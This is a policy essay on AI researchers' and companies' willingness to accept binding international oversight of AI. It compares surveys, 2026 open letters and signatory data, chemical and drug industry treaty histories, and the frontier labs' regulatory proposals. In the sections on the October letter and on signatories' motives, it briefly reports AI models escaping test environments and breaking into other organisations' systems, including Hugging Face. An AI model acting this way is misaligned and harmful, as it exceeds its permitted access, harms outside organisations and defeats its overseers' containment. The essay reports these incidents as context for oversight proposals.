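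*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers attitudes to regulation, but only for AI systems that might have experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI researchers averaged −0.09 on whether governments should regulate such systems now, compared with 0.81 among the public. The researchers opposed a ban (−0.91) and opposed governments never acting even more strongly (−1.17). They most favored developers adopting safeguards (0.79). If they feel the same about AI in general, many would like companies to be careful but are undecided about whether governments should require it.

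Researchers who agree that some authority is necessary may also want it for different purposes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their three main worries from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power, chosen by 23.5%. An inspectorate that looked only for dangerous cyber abilities would miss the main concerns of most of these experts.

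In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey that asked foreign-policy experts for predictions about binding agreements. It did not ask AI researchers for their preferences. The experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, but more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented.

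The gap is most obvious for China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes, as future work, a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to deal with them. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, though perhaps some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries.

### Twenty-five interviews

Unlike scores, interviews can reveal why people would refuse a rule. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at American or British frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The sample wasn't random, and ten people came through recommendations and personal contacts.

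Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry is that AI systems could design better AI systems, which would design better ones still, faster than people could follow. But the group disagreed over whether to set "red lines" that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some feared that a limit set too early would block useful work. Others thought a precise limit would measure the wrong thing and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. One researcher at a frontier developer said it would be "a nightmare to get people to verify" that they were following the rules.

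These are mostly doubts about whether a rule would work, and better methods of inspection could answer some of them. A few interviewees objected more fundamentally that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Almost all interviewees favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. These reports would be a legal duty, but a company could be required to submit them only to its own government.

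The interviews contain only hints about national differences. A professor at a Chinese university said that people on the Chinese social network Weibo doubted that runaway self-improvement was possible, and that China's AI companies cared more about applications and making money. Other interviewees described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain and contrasted it with attitudes in Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues rightly call these comparisons speculative, since the Chinese evidence is largely one professor's impression.

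Even if the impression is accurate, it could either raise or lower acceptance of oversight. A company that thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy has little reason to submit to inspectors looking for it, but it also gives up little by promising never to build it. The interviewers had an optional question about an international treaty against AI systems that copy or improve themselves on their own, which might have helped here, but they don't report how the answers divided.

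Interviewees' views seemed to depend more on their employer than on their nationality. Staff at frontier developers said they discussed self-improving AI regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot. Some interviewees suggested a selection effect, in which believers leave universities to join frontier developers. An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also found that many skilled AI experts had come across few of the basic ideas of AI safety. A researcher might therefore have colleagues in many countries without hearing the argument for international oversight from any of them.

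### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on AI progress. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It also said that a company or country could not easily slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on.

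The signatories' only request, according to the full text reproduced by the AI commentator thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a public call, the second step of acceptance, but only for preparation. Meeting the request would not yet impose new duties on developers or give inspectors a right to enter laboratories. Business Standard notes that the statement doesn't describe what the eventual mechanisms should look like.

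The statement's loose wording helped it attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI likely to be catastrophic, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the statement was deliberately ambiguous and thought this was the right choice. But the ambiguity makes the signatures harder to interpret. For example, Dean Ball and Micah Carroll of OpenAI both signed. Ball wanted a plan in case slowing down became necessary and thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, while Carroll wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent.

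### The October letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a more specific request, for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would set industry-wide standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, eventually making the register public. Developers would at first have to test such models under independent oversight, on computers with no connection to outside networks.

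The letter followed several incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the signatories blamed the incidents partly on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures could have prevented. They also argued that voluntary promises were not enough.

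This is also a public call, but for something much closer to binding oversight than the July statement requested. The scientists called on developers to adopt strict containment at once and on governments to create the formal regime. Neither news report mentions penalties or a power to stop a project, so the body might resemble an aviation standards agency more than a nuclear inspectorate.

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026 and suggested a binding treaty as the eventual goal. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports that some signatories worked or had worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and China's Baidu.

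| | Red Lines call, September 2025 | Staff statement, July 2026 | Scientists' letter, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | International agreement on what AI must not do | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI development | International body for containment standards and incidents |
| Addressed to | All governments | The US government | Governments and AI developers |
| Signatories | Over 200 scientists, politicians and public figures | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day | About 400 scientists |
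| Would the request, if granted, bind developers? | Yes, through a later treaty or national law | Not yet | Probably, depending on the body's powers |

### Who signed and who didn't

A signature shows that one person was willing to be associated with one text. Drawing conclusions about researchers in general also requires knowing who could have signed but chose not to.

A copy of the July statement's signatory list saved on its first day, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These four American companies account for 1,116 of the 1,134 names, so at most 18 came from all other AI companies combined, including the Chinese ones. The statement was addressed to the US government, and employees of DeepSeek or Alibaba had little reason to petition it. The list therefore shows agreement among staff at rival American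 companies but provides almost no evidence of agreement between countries.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) calls the signatories researchers in its headline, but they also include recruiters, salespeople and programme managers. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many signatories do work that an inspector would examine.

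Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the statement with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. By this estimate, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatures came from all over Google. The other 96% may have disagreed, worried about their careers or not seen the statement in its first day.

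The share of signatories at each company does not fit well with the idea that foreign business makes people favour oversight. Google has by far the oldest and broadest foreign business of the three, but the lowest share. Anthropic has the highest, although it had given up Chinese-owned customers the year before. Anthropic's emphasis on the dangers of AI may better explain the pattern, but so may the fact that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed.

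Signing the statement was also less risky for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who were publicly agreeing with their employers. Both companies endorsed it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing still wasn't free of risk for everyone, since 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, withheld their names.

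In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, says that he signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere too. He rejects the charge that supporters of AI regulation want to shut out competitors or advertise their products. His account is good evidence about his own motives and some evidence about his acquaintances', but sincerely agreeing with a request for tools doesn't show that a person would accept an inspector's order to stop work.

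Comparing the July statement with the Red Lines call suggests that some support is lost when the request becomes binding. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed both, but Amodei signed only the July statement. This is only one comparison, the two texts had different organisers, and people decline to sign things for many reasons.

### Fear of the technology or friends abroad

Signatories mainly cited risk and competition as their reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that nobody would leave unless others did too. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that changing the pace would be hard and would require preparation. Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote that safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new dangers. None of the comments reproduced by thezvi and Business Standard mentions foreign colleagues or customers as a reason for signing. But nobody had asked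 the signatories about such ties, and people don't always know what has influenced them.

The recent security failures probably mattered as well. The July statement appeared about a week after news that an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. That news could have changed researchers' minds about oversight even if their ties to foreign colleagues had stayed the same.

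Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the October letter, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with them, did not. All three have colleagues around the world. LeCun has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of a threat to human existence. The same split had appeared in October 2025, when Hinton and Bengio backed a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. At about that time, LeCun was accusing Amodei of intellectual dishonesty for warning of AI's dangers while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Three people are too few to generalise from, but these three have similarly international careers and differ in their view of the risk.

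Researchers' views about risk don't fully explain what they would accept either. In the University College London survey, researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely to favour developing AI fast, so believing in powerful AI can make people less inclined to restrain it. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed were worried about automated AI research, but they disagreed about red lines. On present evidence, fear of the technology predicts support for control better than foreign ties do, although even frightened researchers may reject a rule they think can't work.

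### A study that would measure both

No published study appears to have measured both cross-border ties and willingness to accept binding international oversight in the same AI researchers. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they asked about trust rather than willingness to accept oversight, and their only data on ties was where people had studied and worked.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed the public, asking the same respondents whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, whether it needed regulation, and whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. The last phrase is useful because it makes respondents weigh cooperation against a loss of sovereignty. A survey of AI researchers could reuse these questions and measure ties from public records, such as each person's foreign co-authors and years spent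 abroad, which would be more reliable than asking people how international they feel.

A survey could also use the paired choices that Roy and Dellmuth planned for Indian business leaders. Respondents would choose between two hypothetical inspectorates that differed in who ran them, whether they could halt a training run, how long they would delay the respondent's own project, and whether Chinese and American rivals also had to obey them.

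This would still leave the selection effect. An exchange programme with more good applicants than places could deal with it by choosing among them at random, then giving the survey to everyone in the draw before the exchange and again two years later. Both those chosen and those not chosen would have wanted to go, so a difference between them could reasonably be attributed to the exchange.

Such a study would be difficult but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 390 responses from each group. If only 17% replied, as in 2019, they would have to approach about 4,600 applicants. At this scale, short funded visits would cost less than year-long fellowships, but would probably change participants less.

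The researchers should first compare all the winners with all the losers, without adjusting for views about risk, because the exchange might work by changing those views. They would also have to persuade frontier developers to let staff answer, and convince researchers in China that an honest answer about foreign inspectors would stay anonymous.

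## When companies with foreign business want binding rules

A company that accepts international oversight may have to pay for inspections, delay its products and let outsiders see how it makes them, while an engineer can support oversight without giving up much. Companies tend to weigh these burdens against what they would get in return, and their reasoning is well documented in testimony, letters to legislators and trade association papers. Some of the most useful records come from American chemical and drug makers, which had to decide in the 1990s whether they could accept international inspectors in their plants. Both industries did business all over the world, but they reached different conclusions.

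### A test for one company

A company gains from a binding rule if this sum is more than zero:

(nc − C) + G + A − S − F

The letters, apart from n, stand for amounts of money per year:

- n is the number of countries whose separate rules the company would otherwise have to follow, and c is the average cost of following one of them, so nc is the cost of following them all.
- C is the cost of following one common rule.
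- G is the company's gain from the burden that the rule puts on its rivals. It is negative if the rule burdens the company and spares them.
- A is the profit from markets that stay open to the company because it, or its government, has joined.
- S is the expected loss from secrets that the rule exposes, meaning the chance that a secret leaks multiplied by what it is worth.
- F is the value of the freedom that the company gives up, for example to change a process or release a product when it likes.

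Foreign ties raise n and often A. They can raise S too, because a company that competes worldwide has more foreign rivals that would like to know its methods. Two companies with the same foreign ties can therefore get opposite results. The table below gives invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, for a paint maker and a vaccine maker that each sell in 20 countries.

| | Paint maker | Vaccine maker |
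|---|---|---|
| Cost saved on 20 national rules (nc) | +20 | +20 |
| Cost of one common rule (C) | −8 | −8 |
| Burden on rivals (G) | +3 | +3 |
| Market access kept (A) | +10 | 0 |
| Secrets exposed (S) | −4 | −15 |
| Freedom lost (F) | −6 | −6 |
| Total | +15 | −6 |

The vaccine maker's expected loss of $15 million comes from a 3% chance each year of losing a formula worth $500 million. If better safeguards cut that chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $5 million and the company would gain $4 million from the rule. More foreign business could also lead the company to favour the rule, but if the chance stayed at 3% and each extra country saved it $1 million, it would have to sell in more than 26 countries. That assumes the extra rivals don't make a leak more likely.

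A lot depends on whether the common rule replaces the national ones. If governments add it to them instead, companies save nothing and still pay C, so the paint maker's gain of 15 becomes a loss of 5.

Real companies have to guess at most of these amounts, especially S and F. The sum also leaves out reputation, which mattered to both chemical and drug makers but had opposite effects on them.

### Why chemical makers accepted inspectors

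The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, lets inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants because many everyday chemicals can also be used to make poison gas. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink and an ingredient of mustard gas.

American chemical companies had not always liked such agreements. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, part of the industry had lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later convinced chemical makers that military work could ruin their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban. Its members no longer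 made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also thought they would get a better treaty if they helped shape it, and expected good publicity for supporting a ban and terrible publicity for opposing one.

Foreign business has little to do with these reasons, but it does more to explain what the companies asked for once talks were under way. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators to widen the inspections. The draft covered plants that made certain listed ingredients, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations wanted every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients to be open to random inspection, which would have put more of the burden on companies elsewhere. The negotiators widened the inspections, but by less than the associations wanted. The US government had liked the proposal at first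 but then helped narrow it to keep inspectors away from secret military sites, so on this point American companies were asking for more international inspection than their own government would accept.

Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, made a similar argument about rivals at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He said that American companies already faced the toughest export controls in the world and that the treaty "forces other nations to do what we are already doing".

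Market access gave them another reason. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists based on their links to weapons and the extent of their civilian use. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading chemicals on the second list with countries that had not joined. The United States had wanted trade limits like this to put pressure on hostile governments, but they would hit American exporters instead if the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. The CMA estimated that this would put $600 million a year in sales at risk, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, an undated fact sheet by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

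That is about 1% of the more than $60 billion in chemical exports that Webber cited for the industry. The trade limits gave companies a good reason to want ratification in 1997, but they can't be why the CMA began supporting a ban 19 years earlier, before the treaty existed.

The companies worried mainly about trade secrets, and they helped write the rules that protected those secrets. Inspectors must normally give 48 hours' notice before visiting a plant that handles chemicals on the second list, and can stay for up to four days. For most other plants, they must give five days' notice and can stay for up to one day. The company can cover sensitive equipment. If another government accuses a plant of breaking the treaty and demands a "challenge inspection", American officials negotiate with the inspectors over which rooms and records they may see, a process called managed access.

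Chemical makers also tried out the inspections in advance. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report by drug-industry experts and the Washington think tank CSIS, credits seven trial inspections at American plants with showing the industry that its secrets would be safe. But the CMA had supported a ban since 1978, and its board formally committed to the treaty in 1987, so the trials probably made companies more comfortable with a decision they had already taken.

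Other tests were less reassuring. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms-control official and a critic of the treaty, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about mock inspections by the US government. At one industrial plant, chemists used soil and water collected outside the buildings to identify the product and some of the steps in making it.

Ten years of inspections suggest that companies could manage this risk. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) wrote for the treaty's 2008 review conference, reports no major problems with how the inspectorate protected confidential information. The ICCA had always backed the treaty and might have played problems down, but its members would have had good reason to complain if inspectors had been leaking their formulas.

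Global chemical companies did not get the common rules that international business is usually said to favour, because countries implemented the treaty unevenly. ICCA complained that more than half of the member states had still not passed the laws the treaty required. The other states' laws differed widely. For example, the share of a listed chemical that a mixture could contain before a company had to report it ranged from 0 to 80%.

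### The companies that objected

The 1997 hearing took place on 15 April, two weeks before the treaty was due to take effect with or without the United States. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, opposed the treaty and invited several business leaders who agreed with him. Their testimony is good evidence of what companies worried about, but it provides little evidence of how many shared those worries.

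Wayne Spears owned a company with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings and sold them around the world. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he didn't want inspectors to see how his plants worked, and that he didn't even let his machine suppliers in. For Spears, success abroad was a reason to keep inspectors out, because it came from methods that foreign competitors couldn't match.

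Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made the most careful case. Dixie made none of the chemicals on the treaty's lists, and he thought the paperwork was manageable. But he said an inspector watching one of its reactors would learn the temperatures, pressures, catalysts and ingredients. Makers of bulk chemicals could accept that, because they compete on the size and location of their plants, and anyone can license their processes or find them in published work. A speciality maker's know-how is often the only thing that sets it apart. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, replied that plants like Dixie's would face no inspections for at least three years, and that the government would then negotiate an agreement on what inspectors could see.

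Some of the objections seem to have rested on a misunderstanding. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on compliance, although Reinsch listed refining among the exempt activities. Two Sterling Chemicals executives took opposing positions in letters with the same date. The company's president, Robert Roten, warned that preparing for a single inspection would cost at least $200,000, while Virgil Waggoner signed the CMA board's letter in favour of ratification.

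Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee a week earlier that large companies cope well with regulation and benefit from it because it keeps smaller competitors out. If he was right, large chemical makers' gains from burdening their rivals came partly at the expense of small American companies, not only foreign ones. But the treaty's supporters and opponents didn't divide neatly by company size. About a third of the CMA's members had sales below $100 million, and an association of more than 260 speciality chemical makers, mostly small, also backed the treaty.

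The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. One of the Senate's conditions was that no sample taken in the United States could leave the country for analysis. This protected trade secrets but left the inspectors more dependent on the country they were inspecting.

### Why drug makers resisted

Between 1995 and 2001, the members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention tried to agree on a protocol to give it inspectors. American drug makers would have been among the companies most affected, because their equipment can also grow germs for weapons.

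Their main association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), accepted some measures. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (August 2000), describes where PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists agreed. Both groups supported yearly declarations of plants that could be misused, and investigations when there was evidence of a violation. They also wanted each site's manager, not a government official, to decide what inspectors could see. But the scientists thought it essential to also visit plants that nobody had accused of a violation, while PhRMA thought these visits weren't worth the risk to companies' secrets and reputations. Chemical makers had already accepted such visits.

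Drug makers had more to lose from a leak. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that a new pesticide took about ten years and $25 million to develop, while a new drug took about 12 years and $194 million. In a 1999 law, the US Congress recognised that a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment. An inspector might be able to steal such a strain by taking a few cells.

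Companies also worried that inspections would hurt their reputations. A chemical company could win public credit for opposing poison gas, but a vaccine maker visited by biological-weapons inspectors might have trouble explaining to customers that the visit was routine. In *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, Woollett (1998), who worked for PhRMA, listed unwarranted damage to companies' reputations among the group's main concerns, along with lost secrets and expensive new rules. Woollett also insisted that any monitoring should presume companies innocent.

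The possible gains for drug makers were smaller. PhRMA doubted that any site inspection could detect a violation, so drug makers had little reason to expect the protocol to restrain dishonest competitors. The draft also does not seem to have included anything like the chemical treaty's ban on trade with countries that had not joined.

Drug makers were used to inspectors, though, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly checks their factories. The CSIS report found 16 similarities between the FDA's practices and the trial inspections it proposed. According to the report, the trials would be more burdensome in only two ways, the size of the team and possibly the length of the visit. The important difference is that passing an FDA inspection allows a drug maker to sell medicines in the United States, whereas passing a biological-weapons inspection would only show that it wasn't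 making weapons.

PhRMA's record is the best evidence that foreign ties didn't determine its position. It supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the White House fact sheet, and then resisted routine visits under the biological protocol. Its members had much the same foreign customers, subsidiaries and colleagues in both cases, but the rules differed. The chemical treaty mainly burdened other companies, and about 1,800 of the roughly 2,000 companies it affected only had to fill in a short form. Most drug makers therefore gave up very little by supporting it.

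The comparison between the two industries is imperfect because the chemical treaty was a finished text with a date attached, while the biological protocol was still a draft. Biological weapons are also much harder to monitor, so some of the drug makers' doubts may have been correct. Will Carpenter, a former Monsanto executive who had represented chemical makers in the treaty talks, put the difficulty of monitoring nuclear weapons at 1, chemical weapons at 10 to 100 and biological weapons at 100 to 1,000.

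Drug makers didn't defeat the protocol by themselves either. According to CSIS, the United States gave three reasons for rejecting the draft in July 2001, and trade secrets were only part of one. It said that traditional arms-control methods couldn't establish whether a country was complying, that inspections would expose defence and business secrets, and that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack export controls.

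Trial inspections might have shown whether the drug makers' fears were justified. The same 1999 law required the government to hold some, but neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration did. James Poupard, one of the CSIS experts, said that companies "have nothing to gain and everything to lose" by volunteering. The companies' fears therefore probably prevented the trials that could have tested them.

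Frontier AI developers may find themselves in the same position. The parameters of a trained model, like a valuable strain of bacteria, are expensive to produce and easy to carry away. Even a developer with customers in every country could have good reason to refuse an inspector who might copy the parameters. It would have less reason if trials showed that an inspector could check what mattered without access to them.

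### CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone scientists played a large part in the Montreal Protocol, but CFC producers also changed their minds about binding limits. American producers had fought such limits since the 1970s. In September 1986, a year before the agreement, their lobby group announced that it would support international limits on the growth of production.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) how these companies feared that the United States would regulate them alone. The US government had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European producers carried on much as before, and by 1986 a lawsuit was pressing the government to go further. American producers therefore preferred a treaty to a national law that would bind them and spare their foreign rivals. If they had expected no regulation at all, they would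 probably have kept opposing a treaty.

European producers faced much less pressure at home than the Americans and exported more. They resisted deep cuts for longer, partly because they stood to lose those exports. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the simple theory that foreign business creates support for common rules.

The American producers' support also had limits. On 4 March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest producer, told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific review reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it hoped to sell the substitutes. Like the chemical weapons treaty, the agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave producers another reason to want their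 governments to join.

The protocol did not require companies to admit international inspectors to their factories. Governments report national production and trade figures, so a company can comply without revealing its manufacturing methods to foreigners. DuPont's change of mind is therefore good evidence that a company may accept a binding limit on its product, but almost no evidence that it would accept foreign inspectors.

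### Rules that protect companies and rules that supervise them

Companies with foreign business often ask for binding international law, including courts and tribunals with real power, but they mostly want it to bind governments. An investment treaty, for example, can stop a host government from seizing a foreign company's factory or singling the company out for unfair treatment, and usually lets the company take the government to international arbitration. The American food company Cargill took Poland to arbitration in 2004, after Polish quotas limited its production of a sweetener.

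Rules of this kind are protective. They do well on the test because the company keeps access to a foreign market, gives up very little freedom, and reveals only what it needs to win its own case. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, is a supervisory rule, under which outsiders check the company.

| Rule | Who must obey | Who can start a case or inspection | What a company may have to reveal |
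|---|---|---|---|
| Investment treaty | The host government | Usually the foreign company | Evidence for its own claim |
| Trade dispute settlement | Member governments | Another government, often at a company's urging | Very little |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments, and companies through national law | The inspectorate, or another government that suspects a violation | Production figures and parts of its plants |
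| Draft UN treaty on business and human rights | Governments, and companies through national law | People who say a company harmed them, in national courts | Internal records, if a court orders it |

An experiment in Costa Rica measured how much companies value protective rules. Kim, Milner and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Global Value Chains*, surveyed 214 companies in farming, mining and manufacturing, mostly through their owners or managers. As in the survey planned for Indian business leaders, respondents chose between two hypothetical policies, up to five times each. The policies varied at random in five ways: how well they protected foreign investments, how far they cut trade barriers, whether they subsidised exports, how actively governments used dispute settlement, and how easily a government could suspend its commitments.

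The answers depended on how a company did business abroad.

- Among multinationals, strong legal protection for investments raised support for a policy by more than 20 percentage points, and no other feature mattered as much.
- Among exporters that also imported, which the study treats as part of global supply chains, it raised support by 15 points and again mattered most.
- Exporters outside such chains cared most about dispute settlement. A policy under which governments used it aggressively gained almost 20 points.

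Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what else a company can rely on. A company in a supply chain has contracts with foreign partners, who also suffer if a government breaks its word and may help put pressure on that government. An exporter without such partners needs its own government to bring a case. This complicates the idea that closer ties create more demand for international authority, because a company with close foreign partners can get some protection from them and may need public dispute settlement less.

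Type of business also predicted preferences better than industry did. Among manufacturers, strong investment protection appealed to exporters and multinationals 26.8 points more than to companies that sold only at home. But the sample was too small to show statistically that multinationals differed from exporters in supply chains or from other exporters, so the ranking among these three groups is only suggestive. About 15% of the companies that received the survey answered it.

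None of the policies would have let a foreign official inspect a company's plant. The experiment is good evidence that deep involvement in world trade makes companies want binding rules for governments, but not that it makes them want to be supervised themselves. Likewise, an AI company that calls for binding rules to keep foreign markets open may not be asking for oversight of its own models.

Business groups have taken a different view of supervision in the long dispute over a UN treaty on companies and human rights. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft "norms" that would have placed human-rights duties directly on companies and had the UN monitor them. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers campaigned against the draft, and in 2004 the UN's human-rights commission declared that the draft had no legal standing. Both groups then supported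 the UN's Guiding Principles of 2011, which ask companies to respect human rights but create no new legal duties.

When Ecuador and South Africa proposed a binding treaty in 2014, the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14 to start negotiations, with 13 abstentions. The employers' organisation opposed the plan and later argued, along with other business groups, that a treaty would undermine the Guiding Principles and discourage investment in poor countries.

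At first they had an obvious complaint about fairness, because the 2014 resolution covered companies with international operations and left out purely local ones. A multinational would have carried a burden that its local rivals did not, which makes G negative. Negotiators extended the draft to all businesses in 2019, but the main business groups continued to oppose it. They were evidently also worried about lawsuits and lost freedom.

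Some multinationals ask for binding rules that they already mostly meet. In 2019 the chocolate companies Mars, Mondelēz and Barry Callebaut called for an EU law that would make companies check their supply chains for human-rights abuses and environmental damage. They were already paying for such checks, and a law would make competitors pay too. When the EU adopted a broader law of this kind in 2024, ExxonMobil, which has at least as much foreign business as any of them, campaigned against it.

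## What AI companies have asked for, signed and resisted

Frontier developers have called for rules on their own business even more publicly than the chocolate makers did. Between 10 June and 14 July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for controlling the most capable models. Less than three months later, all three companies signed a much weaker pledge at the White House.

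### Three plans and an American referee

The strictest plan is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has to certify. Models above a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

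The detailed version is more cautious. The proposal in Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would read the company's unredacted risk reports and could publish their disagreements. But Anthropic only offers a range of options for stopping a dangerous model, one of which would require the government to go to court first.

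Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices the American brokers who fund it, under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before entering the US market. Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

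Altman's plan, published in the Financial Times on 1 July, is the most international and the vaguest. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal for a forum of government representatives and independent experts. The forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow the rules. Two weeks later, Lehane (2026) explained in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing in the United States. But the evaluator in OpenAI's June blueprint would not be able to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

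| | Amodei (Anthropic) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Altman (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test | Independent evaluators or a government agency | A new standards body, mostly funded by industry, with federal agencies | The federal government at home; the forum's experts would analyse risks internationally |
| Who could block a release | The government, perhaps only through a court | Nobody at first; later, models that failed could not enter the US market | Not the evaluator at home; the forum could withhold AI from those who broke its rules |
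| Who would lead | The US government at home, and a coalition of democracies abroad | The United States, with shared international standards to follow | The United States, in a forum with other governments |

All three plans are public calls, the second step of acceptance, and most of what they call for isn't international oversight. An American regulator is a domestic authority for an American company. Amodei does want democracies to coordinate their rules and share chips, but with "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". Hassabis's body would be a foreign authority only for foreign developers. France's Mistral and China's Alibaba, for example, would have to pass an American test to sell a frontier model in the United States.

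Altman's forum might give other governments some say over OpenAI. He wrote that it could act as a "governance mechanism over the labs". But its main means of pressure would be access to advanced models, which works best on countries and companies that don't have them, and OpenAI already does.

OpenAI's idea of an international body also seems to have narrowed since 2023, when its leaders imagined an agency that could inspect and audit. In February 2026 Altman still expected the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). But after meeting G7 leaders in June, Lehane described the forum as a space for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). That would leave out China. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis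 Hassabis issues call to action* raises the same problem with Hassabis's plan, since it isn't clear why China would listen to an American standards body.

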